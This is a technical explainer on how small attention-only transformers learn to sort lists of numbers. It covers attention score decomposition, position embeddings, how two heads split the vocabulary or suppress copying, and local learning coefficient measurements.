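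The direct path would be well suited to this. When no number repeats, the next output must be larger than the current number, whatever else the list contains. Row 20 of $D$ could therefore hold strongly negative entries for 0 to 20 without ever causing an error. In McDougall's design, the embeddings are 96 numbers long and the vocabulary has only 52 tokens, so $D$ can have full rank, while the head's tables are limited to rank 48. Full rank is enough for the entries in every row to change sharply at the current number. However, the head uses the same embeddings and unembedding, so training can't adjust $D$ independently of the QK and OV matrices.

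The direct path has no access to the list, so it can't choose between the numbers above $x$. It can only favor those that are more likely on average. The models that Bagiński and Kolly trained without an attention layer have only this path, so they illustrate the task of predicting with it alone. In McDougall's design, if the current number is 20, then 22 is 41/49 as likely as 21 to come next. A model that predicts from the current number alone would therefore do best with a logit for 21 only 0.18 higher than for 22. The head has to overcome this slight preference when 21 is missing from the list. In the invented table, 22 leads 21 by 2.0, which is easily enough.

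The effect of the trained direct path is unknown. Qi and Zhong, Urdshals and Urdshals, and McDougall's published summary all describe the QK and OV matrices, but none reports a measurement of $D$.

The closest thing to evidence is the hardest list for Qi and Zhong's distinct-number model, a shuffled [0, 6, 7, …, 14], where each copy of 0 probably gets more attention than 6. If each number raised only its own logit, and all by the same amount, 0 would lead 6 by at least a third of that amount when the two 0s and the 6 share all the attention. The model correctly outputs 6, so something must offset that lead. The direct path could do so, but attention to 7 and 8 could also raise 6, as in McDougall's explanation, or the diagonal entry for 6 could be larger than the one for 0. Replacing the direct path's contribution with its average over all current numbers, while leaving the head's output unchanged,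 would show whether the correct output for this list depends on that path.

The two-head model that Urdshals and Urdshals trained without LayerNorm provides a weaker hint. Early in training, it went through a stage with very regular QK and OV matrices and only 20% accuracy. Always guessing one more than the current number, and 0 at the separator, would be right in 10 of 51 cases, or 19.6%. If the reported accuracy counts single predictions, the model may have been predicting without using the list at that stage. The match could also be a coincidence, since the head was active and could have contributed to the guesses.

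### Stripes beside the diagonal

When Urdshals and Urdshals trained McDougall's design with a single head, the QK and OV matrices first developed the expected sorting pattern. Late in training, off-diagonal stripes appeared in the OV matrix and remained. A stripe parallel to the diagonal means that attending to any number in the range has roughly the same effect on the logit of the number a fixed distance away. For example, if attending to 12 raises the logit for 10, attending to 42 raises the logit for 40.

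McDougall's explanation requires this kind of regularity, because close triples occur throughout the range and the correction must work for all of them. The explanation predicts a positive stripe on the side of the smaller outputs and a negative one on the side of the larger outputs. Urdshals and Urdshals don't discuss the signs of the stripes or connect them with close triples. The shape of the stripes fits the explanation but isn't enough to confirm it.

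The model also doesn't need clean stripes to sort correctly. In an earlier post on the same design, Urdshals and Urdshals reported that the one-head model reached 100% accuracy at around step 100, while the stripes formed at around step 1,000. Before then, the off-diagonal part of the OV matrix was noisier. This noisy version may already have contained the side effects that close triples need, and the stripes may only have made them more uniform.

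The stripes could instead be a by-product of simplification. The combined rank of the QK and OV matrices fell around the time that they formed, and the earlier post suggests that the striped pattern is simpler than the noisy one. There is a mathematical reason to expect stripes in a simpler matrix. A table with a perfectly sharp diagonal and zeros everywhere else has a rank of 51 for 51 numbers. With a lower rank, a head can approximate it by adding up waves of the form

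$$\cos(\omega(o-s)+\varphi),$$

each of which has rank 2. Here $s$ is the attended number, $o$ is the output, $\omega$ sets the spacing of the wave and $\varphi$ shifts it sideways. The waves reinforce one another along the diagonal and only partly cancel elsewhere, which leaves ripples parallel to it.

If every $\varphi$ is zero, the ripples are the same on both sides of the diagonal. Attending to 24 then affects 22 and 26 equally, which would help with $y$ but also promote numbers that are too high. Shifting the waves makes the two sides different without increasing the rank. Comparing the average entries just below and just above the attended number would therefore help distinguish a useful correction from a by-product.

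The two-head model without LayerNorm also developed stripes parallel to the OV diagonal, but in this model they appeared while it was learning to sort. Its loss then fell sharply, although it never reached 100% accuracy. The QK matrices were changing during the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stripes alone.

### Why attention alone doesn't determine the prediction

The logits depend on the direct path plus a sum of OV rows weighted by attention, so the most-attended number does not automatically become the output. Some of the two-layer models studied by Gatmiry and colleagues don't need their second attention layer. In these models, the head also passes on a mixture of nearby numbers, and the prediction can be right even when the most-attended number is not the next one. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the MLPs and the unembedding pick out the answer. McDougall's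 model has no MLPs, so the OV matrix and the unembedding can pick out the answer without them, at least in close triples.

An attention plot can therefore make a correct step look like a mistake, or hide a real mistake. For example, with the invented values used above, a head that puts 60% of its attention on 22 and 40% on the current number, 20, attends most to the right answer. But the logit is 7.6 for 20 and only 5.2 for 22, so without help from the direct path, the model would write 20 again.

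## What do the value and position embeddings contribute?

The QK matrix gives attention scores computed from tokens alone. In most of the sorters, though, the vector that enters the head is the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. Call the token's embedding its *value embedding*, since it depends on the value of the number. (It has nothing to do with the value vectors that a head averages.)

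### The four terms of an attention score

Let the current number $q$ be at position $i$, and let the head compare it with a number $k$ at position $j$. Write $e$ for value embeddings, $p$ for position embeddings and $A$ for $W_Q W_K^T$. Without LayerNorm and constant terms, the score before scaling is

$$(e_q+p_i)\,A\,(e_k+p_j)^T = \underbrace{e_q A e_k^T}_{\text{value–value}} + \underbrace{e_q A p_j^T}_{\text{value–position}} + \underbrace{p_i A e_k^T}_{\text{position–value}} + \underbrace{p_i A p_j^T}_{\text{position–position}}$$

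The value–value term in the QK matrix is the only term that compares two numbers, so the model can't determine which numbers are larger than the current one without it.

The value–position term combines the current number with the position of the attended token. Because the unsorted half is shuffled, a token's position there doesn't indicate its number. But position does distinguish the two halves of the sequence, so a head could use this term to ignore the sorted half and the separator. The benefit would be small. At the ninth number of a list of ten, it would leave 9 tokens to exclude instead of 19, which would lower the score margin needed for 99% attention on the answer from about 7.5 to 6.8.

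The position–position term could also tell the halves apart, since that doesn't depend on the current number. But it can't find the next number in a shuffled list. A model can still sort with attention that depends only on position, but it needs a different method, in which every number in the list contributes to the output. *Positional Attention* (2024) proposes this kind of attention for algorithmic tasks such as sorting, to help models handle ranges of values that training didn't cover.

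The position–value term depends on how far the output has progressed and which number is being attended to. It could raise the attention scores of small numbers at the start of the output and of large numbers near the end.

This expansion applies only when the model adds a position vector to each token. Dive into Deep Learning's *Positional Information* describes two other common schemes. One rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and the other subtracts a distance penalty from the attention scores.

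### What position does in a trained sorter

In their distinct-number model, Qi and Zhong found that the position of the attended token had minimal effect on the scores. Both terms that contain $p_j$ are therefore close to irrelevant, and the head doesn't rely on position to ignore the sorted half.

The position of the current number affected the attention scores. Towards the end of the output, the position–value term shifted them in favor of larger numbers, but too weakly to change the triangular pattern of the QK matrix.

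Position embeddings also pass through $W_V$ and $W_O$, so they can affect the output directly when the head attends to them. Qi and Zhong found that each one adds the same information to the logits, wherever it is in the sequence. Call this shared contribution $r$. Since the attention weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_j a_j\,(OV[t_j] + r) = \sum_j a_j\,OV[t_j] + r.$$

The logits shift by the same $r$ however the head divides its attention. This shift may make some outputs slightly more likely in general, but it carries no information about the list or how much of the output the model has produced.

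Qi and Zhong report all three findings in words and plots, without effect sizes. They also leave out the direct path to the output, through which the position embedding of the current number adds $p_i W_U$ to the logits. That contribution can differ between positions, so it could make large outputs more likely near the end without involving the head.

### Why later positions favor larger numbers

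In a sorted list, a number's place is a clue to its size. Take $k$ numbers drawn without repeats from the values 1 to $n$. As in the calculation of the mean gap, each slot between or beside these numbers contains $(n-k)/(k+1)$ missing values on average. Below the $i$-th smallest number there are $i$ of these slots and $i-1$ other numbers from the list, so its average value is

$$i + i\,\frac{n-k}{k+1} = \frac{i(n+1)}{k+1}.$$

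If the vocabulary starts at 0, as in Qi and Zhong's model, the average is one lower. For their lists of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 15, it is $16i/11 - 1$.

The clue is much stronger in these lists than in McDougall's design. The table compares the two for three places in the sorted list, assuming that the model guesses from the place alone:

| Place in sorted list | 10 from 15: average | Possible values | Best guess is right | 10 from 51: average | Possible values | Best guess is right |
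|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0–5 | 67% | 3.7 | 0–41 | 20% |
| 5th | 6.3 | 4–9 | 28% | 22.6 | 4–45 | 6% |
| 10th | 13.5 | 9–14 | 67% | 46.3 | 9–50 | 20% |

In both cases, place is most informative at the two ends. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained transformers to sort items by shape, then color, then texture. Their one-layer models used correlations between items and output positions, such as the lowest-ranked item always coming first and the highest-ranked always coming last, but failed to sort the items in the middle.

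A number sorter also receives the current number, and the number and its position together predict the next number better than either does alone. Suppose the current number is 20 in McDougall's design, which leaves 30 possible values above it. If 20 is the second number in the sorted list, eight of those values are still to come, so the next number has a 27% chance of being 21 and is on average 3.4 above 20. If 20 is the eighth number, only two are still to come, so the chance of 21 drops to 7% and the average gap rises to 10.3.

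When no number repeats, the model doesn't need position to find the right answer. The current number's place in the sorted list can be worked out by counting how many numbers in the list are no larger than it. Position can then help only where attention or copying is imprecise, so Qi and Zhong regard the shift towards larger numbers as a bias picked up from the training data. If numbers repeat, the model needs some kind of counter, and position can serve as one.

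The shift may also help the filter. When the current number is the ninth of ten, the correct output is the largest number in the list. A preference for larger numbers would then be enough to find it, just as a preference for smaller ones is enough at the separator. At this step the filter also has the most tokens to exclude, and the ranking has only one candidate left, so favoring larger numbers does no harm. In the middle of the output, the same preference would work against the ranking. Qi and Zhong don't test whether the shift improves the predictions. One could test this by replacing the position embedding of the current number with the average over all output positions and measuring the change in loss.

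### What the QK formula leaves out

Urdshals and Urdshals compute the QK matrix from $W_E$ alone, so their tables contain only the value–value term. This gives the right attention pattern if the three other terms, even if they are large, add nearly the same amount to the score of every token that the head can attend to, because an equal shift doesn't change the softmax output.

Qi and Zhong's results support this assumption for the terms that involve the attended token's position. They partly support it for the position–value term, which varies, but too little to matter. But their model has one head, 15 numbers and no LayerNorm. In McDougall's design, LayerNorm rescales the sum of the value and position embeddings, so the position can also change the size of the value's contribution. However, position predicts the answer less well when the lists contain ten numbers from 51, so the model gains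 less from using it.

With lists of fixed length, the separator is always in the same place, so the head always receives its value embedding added to the same position embedding. Training can only adjust their sum. The preference for small numbers that the separator needs could therefore lie in either embedding or be divided between them. A table built from $W_E$ would include only the value embedding's share, so a flat or irregular separator row wouldn't show that the model handles the first output badly. Adding the separator's position embedding before computing the row would show whether the preference is there.

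### Models with no position embeddings

Gatmiry and colleagues removed the position embeddings, and their models still reached 100% accuracy on lists of the training length, some with only one attention layer in use. This is the most direct evidence that sorting doesn't require position embeddings. For distinct numbers, a model can get all the information it needs from the value embeddings and the causal mask.

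They say they removed the position embeddings both to test longer lists and because, in preliminary runs, models with these embeddings learned more complicated algorithms that were hard to interpret. In those models, each token attended to itself, and the models needed this self-attention to make accurate predictions. The paper includes no data from these runs.

This appears to conflict with Qi and Zhong's finding that position hardly matters, but differences between the models could explain it. In a one-layer attention-only sorter, a head that attends to the current number copies that number to the output, which is the error the filter has to prevent. In a model with two layers and MLPs, the first head's output also goes to an MLP and a second head, so attending to the current token could be a way to transform its embedding before those later parts use it. One study also used lists of ten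 numbers chosen from 15, while the other most often used 16 chosen from 256. No one has published a comparison that changes only the depth or only the task, so the cause is still unknown.

Having a later layer's heads attend to their own positions isn't always so important. McDougall's previous puzzle was a model that adds numbers digit by digit. *Mech Interp Challenge October* reports that the heads in that model's second attention layer mostly attended to their own positions but seemed to matter less than the main heads in the first layer. They probably cleaned up the first layer's output.

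Li and McClelland's sorting results are another reason not to assume that position embeddings help. Their two-layer models did worse with standard position encodings, fixed or learned, than with random labels in ascending order, both at the training lengths and on longer sequences.

### How can a dot product express "just above me"?

With position out of the way, the value–value term has to produce high scores just above the current number and low scores everywhere else. It does so through a dot product between a query that depends only on $q$ and a key that depends only on $k$. As the hump-shaped scores described earlier show, two entries in each vector are enough for

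$$-(k-q-m)^2,$$

give or take a constant for each row. The score peaks at a distance $m$ above the current number. The peak can't be further away than $m = 1.5$, or a number two above the current one would outscore a number one above it. At exactly 1.5, those two numbers get the same score.

The hump is symmetric and peaks 1.5 above the current number, so the current number scores the same as a number 3 above it. If the gap to the next-larger number is more than 3, the current number scores higher than the right answer. That would happen at 51% of gaps in McDougall's design and at 82% when a list has 16 numbers from 256. A useful score has to rise steeply just above the current number and then fall slowly.

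Two entries can in fact produce such a shape, but only with absurdly large numbers. Take the score

$$-k - 43^{\,q-k+1},$$

which needs only the query entries $-1$ and $-43^{q+1}$ and the key entries $k$ and $43^{-k}$. For numbers well above $q$, the power is close to zero and the score falls by about 1 per value. At $q$ itself the power is 43, which puts the current number below every number up to 42 above it, the widest gap possible in McDougall's design. Smaller numbers score far lower still. The ranking is also correct, although a number one above the current one beats a number two above it by only 0.02. The trouble is that the second query entry has to grow by a factor of about $10^{80}$ between current number 0 and current number 49. Training that starts from small weights won't get there.

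With more entries, ordinary weights are enough. As with the copying table, a head with few entries can approximate a sharp filter by a sum of waves. Each additional entry adds a shorter wave and makes the edge steeper. For $n$ numbers and $r$ entries, scores rise from low to high over roughly $n/r$ numbers. With 51 numbers, the rise covers about 25 numbers for two entries, 5 for ten and 1 for the 48 entries of a head in McDougall's design. With 256 numbers and 64 entries, sizes that Gatmiry and colleagues used, the edge is about 4 numbers wide, which is narrower than their mean gap of 15.1 but too wide to separate neighboring values cleanly.

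A shortage of embedding entries would explain why larger vocabularies are harder. In models trained on 512 numbers, Gatmiry and colleagues plotted the first layer's scores for current number 250 and found them noisy across the whole range. They also varied the length of the embeddings with the vocabulary fixed at 256. At a length of 32, all 70 trained models they counted needed the second attention layer to sort, and at 80 none did. They suggest that longer embeddings have room for more nearly perpendicular directions, so the model can order the candidates with smaller weights, but they didn't measure the weights to confirm this. The comparison of $10^{80}$ with ordinary weights is an extreme case of the same trade-off between embedding length and weight size.

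McDougall's two-head model has plenty of entries for its vocabulary, yet two of its behaviors look like the effects of an attention score that peaks a few places above the current number and then falls. In the close triples described earlier, the head often attends more to the largest number than to the correct one. *Mech Interp Challenge November* also reports that lists with large jumps can make the model fail. McDougall attributes these failures to the rarity of large jumps in the training data. The two explanations are compatible, because training would do little to correct scores that the model seldom uses.

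### How the number embeddings are arranged

The published analyses of these number sorters study the QK and OV matrices, which combine the embeddings with a head's weights. None examines the arrangement of the learned embeddings directly. Many arrangements can give the same QK matrix, because a matching change to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can undo a change to the embeddings.

The closest study is Li and McclellandLi and McClelland's, which used two-layer models with MLPs. Each of their three features had five values in a fixed order, such as circles before squares before pentagons, and each value had its own embedding weights. For shape and color, neighboring values had more similar weights than distant ones, as measured by dot products, and the weights for different features were mostly perpendicular. The pattern was weaker for texture, which decides the order only when shape and color are tied.

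They also tracked how closely the similarities matched an idealized pattern in which each value is represented by a bell curve centered on its rank. All three features began to become ordered at the same time. Later in training, color fit the pattern better, while shape moved away from it. So a model can sort well without keeping its embeddings in a neat line. Because the study used only five values per feature, it can't show how a model would arrange 51 or 256 numbers.

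The closest measure for number sorters is an indirect one from *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*. Urdshals and Urdshals argue that only the difference between two numbers should matter for sorting, so the pair 5 and 7 should get the same score as 30 and 32. The QK matrix would then be uniform along lines parallel to the diagonal. Their measure compares each entry with its neighbors along such a line and across it, and is higher when the matrix is more regular along the line. Replying to a reader, they agreed that this choice of measure is somewhat arbitrary but expected similar measures to give largely the same results.

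The measure reached about 1.75 in the two-head model, 1.25 without LayerNorm, 0.8 without weight decay and 0.35 without either. A regular table is evidently not necessary for sorting, since the model with the lowest value sorted with 100% accuracy, while the one lacking only LayerNorm reached about 90%. Adding different constants to the rows of a QK matrix can also change the measure without changing any attention weight.

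A score that depends only on the difference between two numbers can come from embeddings on a circle, where the dot product of two vectors depends on the angle between them. McDougall found that the final layer of the addition model places the digits 0 to 9 at even intervals around such a circle. This suits addition, because the last digit returns to 0 after 9. In a sorter, a full circle would put 50 next to 0, so the numbers would have to lie along an arc, or on several circles with different spacings. Plotting the keys $W_E W_K$ along their main directions of variation would show whether a trained sorter uses either arrangement.

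## How do several attention heads share the work?

In McDougall's two-head model, one head handles the numbers from roughly 28 to 37, and the other, which McDougall calls the more important, handles most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals named this arrangement *vocabulary-splitting* and traced how it forms during training. A single head can sort the same lists with 100% accuracy, so the task doesn't require the split.

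### How two heads make one prediction

Because each head has its own softmax, it has to attend to something even when the next number is outside its range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full attention to a number in a head's own range adds 10 to that number's logit, and that attention to any other number adds nothing. The current number is 26, and the larger numbers in the list are 30 and 41. The head for 28 to 37 attends to 30 and adds 10 to its logit. If the other head, whose range includes 41, attended only to 41, it would add 10 to the logit of 41, and 30 and 41 would tie. If it instead puts 95% of its attention on 30 and 5% on 41, it adds only 0.5 to the logit of 41, which leaves 30 ahead by 9.5.

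So a head still has to attend to the next number even when it doesn't copy that number, because otherwise it would attend to a wrong number that it does copy. But it doesn't have to rank the numbers outside its range against one another, so only part of each row needs a careful ranking. In the example, the second head could give 30, 33 and 37 the same score, since attending to any of them adds nothing.

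This may be why each range is a block of neighboring numbers. Suppose one head copied the even numbers and the other copied the odd ones. If the list contained both 22 and 23, the odd head would have to attend to 22 to avoid copying 23, so it would need to rank the even numbers as finely as the odd ones. With blocks, this problem arises only at the boundaries, such as between 37 and 38.

### How the split forms during training

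Urdshals and Urdshals trained McDougall's two-head design from scratch with a weight decay of 0.005. They used 150,000 lists in batches of 512, so one pass through the data takes 293 steps.

Along with the loss and the matrices, the researchers tracked two measures of the model's complexity. The *circuit rank* is the sum of the ranks of all the QK and OV matrices. An untrained two-head model has four of these matrices, each of rank 48, so its circuit rank is 192. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) estimates complexity from the breadth of the low-loss region around the weights.

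The model learns to sort in roughly the first hundred steps, after seeing only about a third of the training lists. The loss drops steeply, the LLC rises, and a diagonal begins to form in both OV matrices. The loss and the LLC then level off. At this stage, the two heads copy overlapping sets of numbers.

The split begins at around step 1,000. The positive parts of the two OV diagonals separate into non-overlapping blocks, and the LLC and the circuit rank both fall. The loss falls further on new lists like those in training, but not on lists whose numbers lie closer together, with a mean gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, so the improvement is specific to the gaps that are common in training. According to *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, the QK matrices settle into clear triangular blocks long after the LLC has stabilized.

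In the finished model, one head handles three ranges and the other handles two, so the heads alternate along the number line. McDougall described a different division for the same design. Urdshals and Urdshals tried three random seeds and found that the number of ranges could vary by one.

They set the boundaries between the stages partly by eye, from changes in the matrices. If they had used only the peaks and troughs of their measures, they would not have counted the overlap as a separate stage.

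### What the LLC measures

Take the trained weights together with all nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume of this region. The LLC is the exponent that describes how fast:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\text{LLC}}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that affects only the slowly changing logarithm. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a simpler version without the logarithm.

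For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value within fixed limits, so the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and the LLC is 1/2. The second model counts as simpler because only one of its weights needs a precise value.

When every weight matters independently, as in the first case, the LLC is half the number of weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that a model with a lower LLC may be much more compressible than its number of weights suggests. The two-head sorter has about 49,000 weights, so its LLC could be at most about 24,500.

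No one can measure this volume directly in a model of that size, so Urdshals and Urdshals add random noise to the weights, keeping them near their trained values, and record the average rise in loss. In most runs they multiply this rise by 512/ln 512, or about 82, to estimate the LLC. Noise raises the loss only a little for a simple solution, so its LLC is low.

The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model in training never quite reaches. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore trust the order of the LLC values at different stages more than the values themselves. They also had to choose how far the noise could move the weights, and looked for settings that could be changed slightly with hardly any effect on the estimate.

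They interpret the fall in the LLC as a sign that split heads are a simpler solution than overlapping heads, because each head copies fewer numbers. The timing fits, but they said in their earlier post that they had no conclusive evidence that the split causes the fall. The LLC also drops slightly in the one-head model, where there is no second head to share the work. When overlapping heads both copy the same number, the model can strengthen one copy and weaken the other with little effect on the output. This should make the LLC lower for overlapping heads, so it isn't obvious that splitting would reduce it.

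### Why closer numbers lead to smaller ranges

The size of the ranges depends on how far apart the numbers in the training lists are. Urdshals and Urdshals explain this by how steeply the scores fall from left to right along a row of the QK matrix, which they call the *QK gradient*. They first divide the area above the diagonal into regions, according to which head copies the numbers in those columns. For a region with $N$ rows, in which row $i$ runs from column $j$ to column $k$, the gradient is

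$$\nabla = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{w_{i,j} - w_{i,k}}{k-j},$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the attention score in row $i$ and column $j$. Only the two ends of each row enter the formula. To get one figure for the whole model, they weight each region by how often training uses it, and divide by the average size of the entries in the QK matrices.

Their argument starts from a row whose scores fall in a straight line, so the scores must fall more steeply to separate candidates that are closer together. For the 99 to 1 split calculated earlier, scores must fall by 1 per unit of value when candidates are 4.6 apart, and by 2 when they are 2.3 apart.

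Suppose the size of the weights limits the total fall in score to 20. A head can then rank a range of 20 numbers if the score falls by 1 per value, but only 10 if it falls by 2. Halving the gaps therefore halves the width of each range, and the heads divide the vocabulary into twice as many ranges. Ranges stop shrinking once softmax gives nearly all the attention to the right number, because steeper scores would then hardly reduce the loss.

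If this is correct, the gradient multiplied by the mean gap should be about the same in every model that splits its vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals fitted a line to this product and got

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{mean gap} = 0.468 + 0.004 \times \text{mean gap}.$$

The smallest mean gap at which their models split the vocabulary is 2.3, and the largest is 18.3. Between these, the product given by the line rises by only 13%, from 0.48 to 0.54, while the mean gap grows eightfold.

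The size of the ranges also grew roughly in proportion to the mean gap. When the vocabulary increased from 52 to 202 tokens, the number of ranges stayed the same and each became wider. When the lists grew from 10 to 20 numbers, the ranges became smaller and more numerous. These results are not fully independent of the constant product. If the scores always fall across a range by a similar amount relative to the overall size of the entries, a wider range automatically has a smaller gradient.

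The paper lists three approximations in its argument, which treats all gaps as equal to the mean, scores as changing linearly along a row, and all rows in a region as equally common in training. It also assumes that a head copies every number in a range equally strongly. The paper does not include a more direct test, which would be to make a trained model's gradients steeper or flatter and check whether the gaps it sorts best change.

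The argument also has a gap. The one-head sorter has a band of high scores that follows the diagonal through the whole vocabulary, and it sorts perfectly. Evidently a row can fall steeply just above the current number even when the vocabulary isn't divided into ranges, though smaller ranges may make steep slopes easier to build.

The split may not be permanent either. The model with 202 tokens first divided the vocabulary into ranges, much as the smaller one did. After further training, its QK matrix developed square patterns that didn't always match the ranges, and one head began to copy numbers from the whole vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals count this model as vocabulary-splitting in their overview but describe its final state as a qualitatively different solution.

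### When one head stops copying

Some two-head models stop dividing the vocabulary between their heads during training. To produce this, Urdshals and Urdshals repeatedly discarded lists with wide average gaps until the mean gap fell to 2.2. A model trained on the remaining lists went through the same early stages and then divided the vocabulary into more ranges than usual. But one head's ranges kept shrinking, and as they did, the LLC fell and the loss on ordinary lists rose.

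Once the ranges could not shrink further, that head's OV diagonal turned negative across the entire vocabulary. The other head copied every number, and the two QK matrices looked alike. Both heads therefore attended to much the same numbers, but one raised a number's logit while the other lowered it, an arrangement called *copy-suppression*.

In a third end state, one head does all the sorting and the other is effectively switched off, with QK and OV matrices that are orders of magnitude smaller.

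Urdshals and Urdshals explain all three states by how much a model gains from a second head. If the lists are varied enough, each head is useful in its own ranges. If they are simpler, the gain is too small to offset weight decay, which shrinks the weaker head. Its weights are then too small to dominate the other head in any range, but it can still make small adjustments everywhere, as the suppressing head does. With even simpler lists, weight decay removes those adjustments too.

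The sizes of the heads fit this explanation. Urdshals and Urdshals classified the models by looking at their matrices. They then compared the weaker head's weight norm with the total for both heads and found that each end state had its own range of values.

Training can turn a split model into a copy-suppressing one, but apparently not the reverse. When the researchers trained the split model further on the lists with closer numbers, it developed copy-suppression. The copy-suppressing model kept its arrangement when they trained it further on ordinary lists. They suggest two reasons. One head's ranges can shrink gradually until it switches to suppression, but there is no such smooth path back. The copy-suppressing model also has a lower LLC, so it lies in a broader region of low loss that is harder to leave. The second reason is weaker because they estimated the two models' LLCs with different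 settings and on different lists.

### Which gaps lead to which end state

In lists drawn at random, the spread of the gaps can't change independently of their mean. If a list contains $k$ numbers and the mean gap is $m$, the variance is

$$\frac{k}{k+2}\,m(m-1).$$

For ten numbers from 51, this gives 14.7, which matches the value Urdshals and Urdshals report. To change the variance while keeping the mean nearly constant, they built lists of ten numbers by drawing each of the nine gaps from a fixed range, starting at 2. They discarded any list that didn't fit between 0 and 50. The nine gaps can't add up to more than 50, so their mean can't exceed 5.6, however wide the allowed range is.

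| Allowed gaps | Mean gap | Variance | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | one active head |
| 2–8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | one active head |
| 2–11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | one active head |
| 2–12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | copy-suppression |
| 2–19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | copy-suppression |
| 2–21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | vocabulary-splitting |
| 2–27 | 5.2 | 11.0 | vocabulary-splitting |

When the mean gap is close to 5, increasing the variance of the gaps thus leads from one active head to copy-suppression and then to splitting. A smaller mean gap can also lead to splitting. At a variance of 3.9, there is one active head when the mean gap is 4.8, but splitting occurs when it is 2.7. This agrees with the argument about slopes, because closer numbers are harder to rank, which makes a second head more useful.

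A surprisingly small change in the training data separates copy-suppression from splitting. Raising the largest allowed gap from 19 to 21 adds only lists with a gap of 20 or 21, which make up about 1.4% of the new dataset by a count of the possible lists. Either these rare lists have a large effect on training, or the outcome near this boundary depends partly on chance. Urdshals and Urdshals found that different seeds sometimes led to different end states for the same kind of list, and in those cases they report the most common one in their overview. They did not study the effect of seeds systematically.

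Other datasets show that the mean and variance together don't determine the result:

| Lists | Mean gap | Variance | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers, wide lists discarded | 2.2 | 2.2 | copy-suppression |
| 23 numbers, random | 2.2 | 2.3 | one active head |
| 22 numbers, random | 2.3 | 2.6 | vocabulary-splitting |
| 10 numbers, wide lists discarded | 2.4 | 2.7 | copy-suppression |
| 21 numbers, random | 2.4 | 2.9 | vocabulary-splitting |

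The first two rows have nearly equal means and variances but different end states, and the same is true of the last three. Among the random lists, copy-suppression also does not appear between the one-head and splitting results, although it could occur in a narrow band of variances between 2.3 and 2.6.

The lists in this table differ in length and range as well as in their gaps. Ten numbers with a mean gap of 2.2 span only about 20 of the 51 values, while 23 numbers with the same mean gap span almost all of them. A longer list also has more tokens for the filter to exclude. Either difference could affect how useful a second head is. So could the shape of the gap distribution, which can differ between datasets even when the mean and variance are the same. Varying one of these factors at a time would help to separate their effects.

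In two setups, the model reached none of the three end states. With lists of only three numbers, the OV matrices looked like copying and copy-suppression, but the heads had different QK matrices, so they didn't attend to the same numbers. Something similar happened when Urdshals and Urdshals put errors into the training answers. They went through each sorted half once and swapped neighbors with a probability of 40% divided by their gap, so the probability was 40% for numbers one apart and 8% for numbers five apart. The correct order was still the most likely one, so the best strategy was to sort normally with less confidence. The model's OV matrices became near opposites, but the LLC never fell.

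### What the suppressing head contributes

To find out what the negative (suppressing) head does, Urdshals and Urdshals took the model trained on lists with a mean gap of 2.2 and replaced the head's output with its average over the dataset. The accuracy stayed the same, but the loss and the entropy of the predictions rose slightly. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more outputs, so the head makes this model slightly more confident.

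A head that lowers the logit of the right answer can still raise the model's confidence in it, because confidence depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. In an invented example, the copying head and the suppressing head both attend fully to 22, the next number. The copying head adds 10 to the logit of 22 and 6 to that of 21, a gap of 4. If the suppressing head adds −1 to 22 and −3 to 21, the gap grows to 6. Between these two outputs, the probability of 22 rises from 98.2% to 99.8%.

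To widen the right answer's lead, the suppressing head has to lower the rivals more than the right answer. If it simply reversed the copying head's effect at a tenth of the strength, it would add −1 to 22 and −0.6 to 21, and 22's lead would shrink from 4 to 3.6. The ablation suggests that the head does lower the rivals more on average, but comparing the off-diagonal entries in the two OV matrices would show which rivals it lowers.

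The name copy-suppression comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. It describes a head in one of the model's last layers that corrects predictions from earlier layers. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict another "love". The head detects this prediction, attends to the "love" already in the text, and lowers the logit for "love", so the correct word "war" becomes more likely.

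The researchers checked this against the head's weights and its behavior on ordinary text. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

In GPT-2 Small, the head instead increases entropy and reduces overconfidence. Removing its direct effect on the output is enough to turn the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

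Urdshals and Urdshals propose that suppressing heads adjust confidence in whichever direction helps, lowering it in GPT-2, which is often wrong, and raising it in the sorter, which is always right. This is plausible, but the evidence for the sorter comes from an ablation in a single trained model. McDougall and colleagues also caution that the effect on confidence in GPT-2 may be incidental, since the head might form for another reason, such as to stop naive copying. They leave open why such heads form.

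In GPT-2, the suppressing head comes after the parts of the model that copy and responds to what they predict. In the sorter, both heads run in parallel in a single layer, so the suppressing head has no access to the other head's output. It attends to the same numbers only because the two heads' QK matrices are similar.

When researchers remove the copying heads in GPT-2, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for their removal. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this *self-repair* to two suppressing heads in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. A one-layer sorter can't repair itself in this way, because its suppressing head lowers the same logits whether or not the copying head is there.

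### One, three and four heads

The one-head model covers the whole vocabulary from early in training. Its LLC falls slightly when the stripes described earlier appear in the OV matrix.

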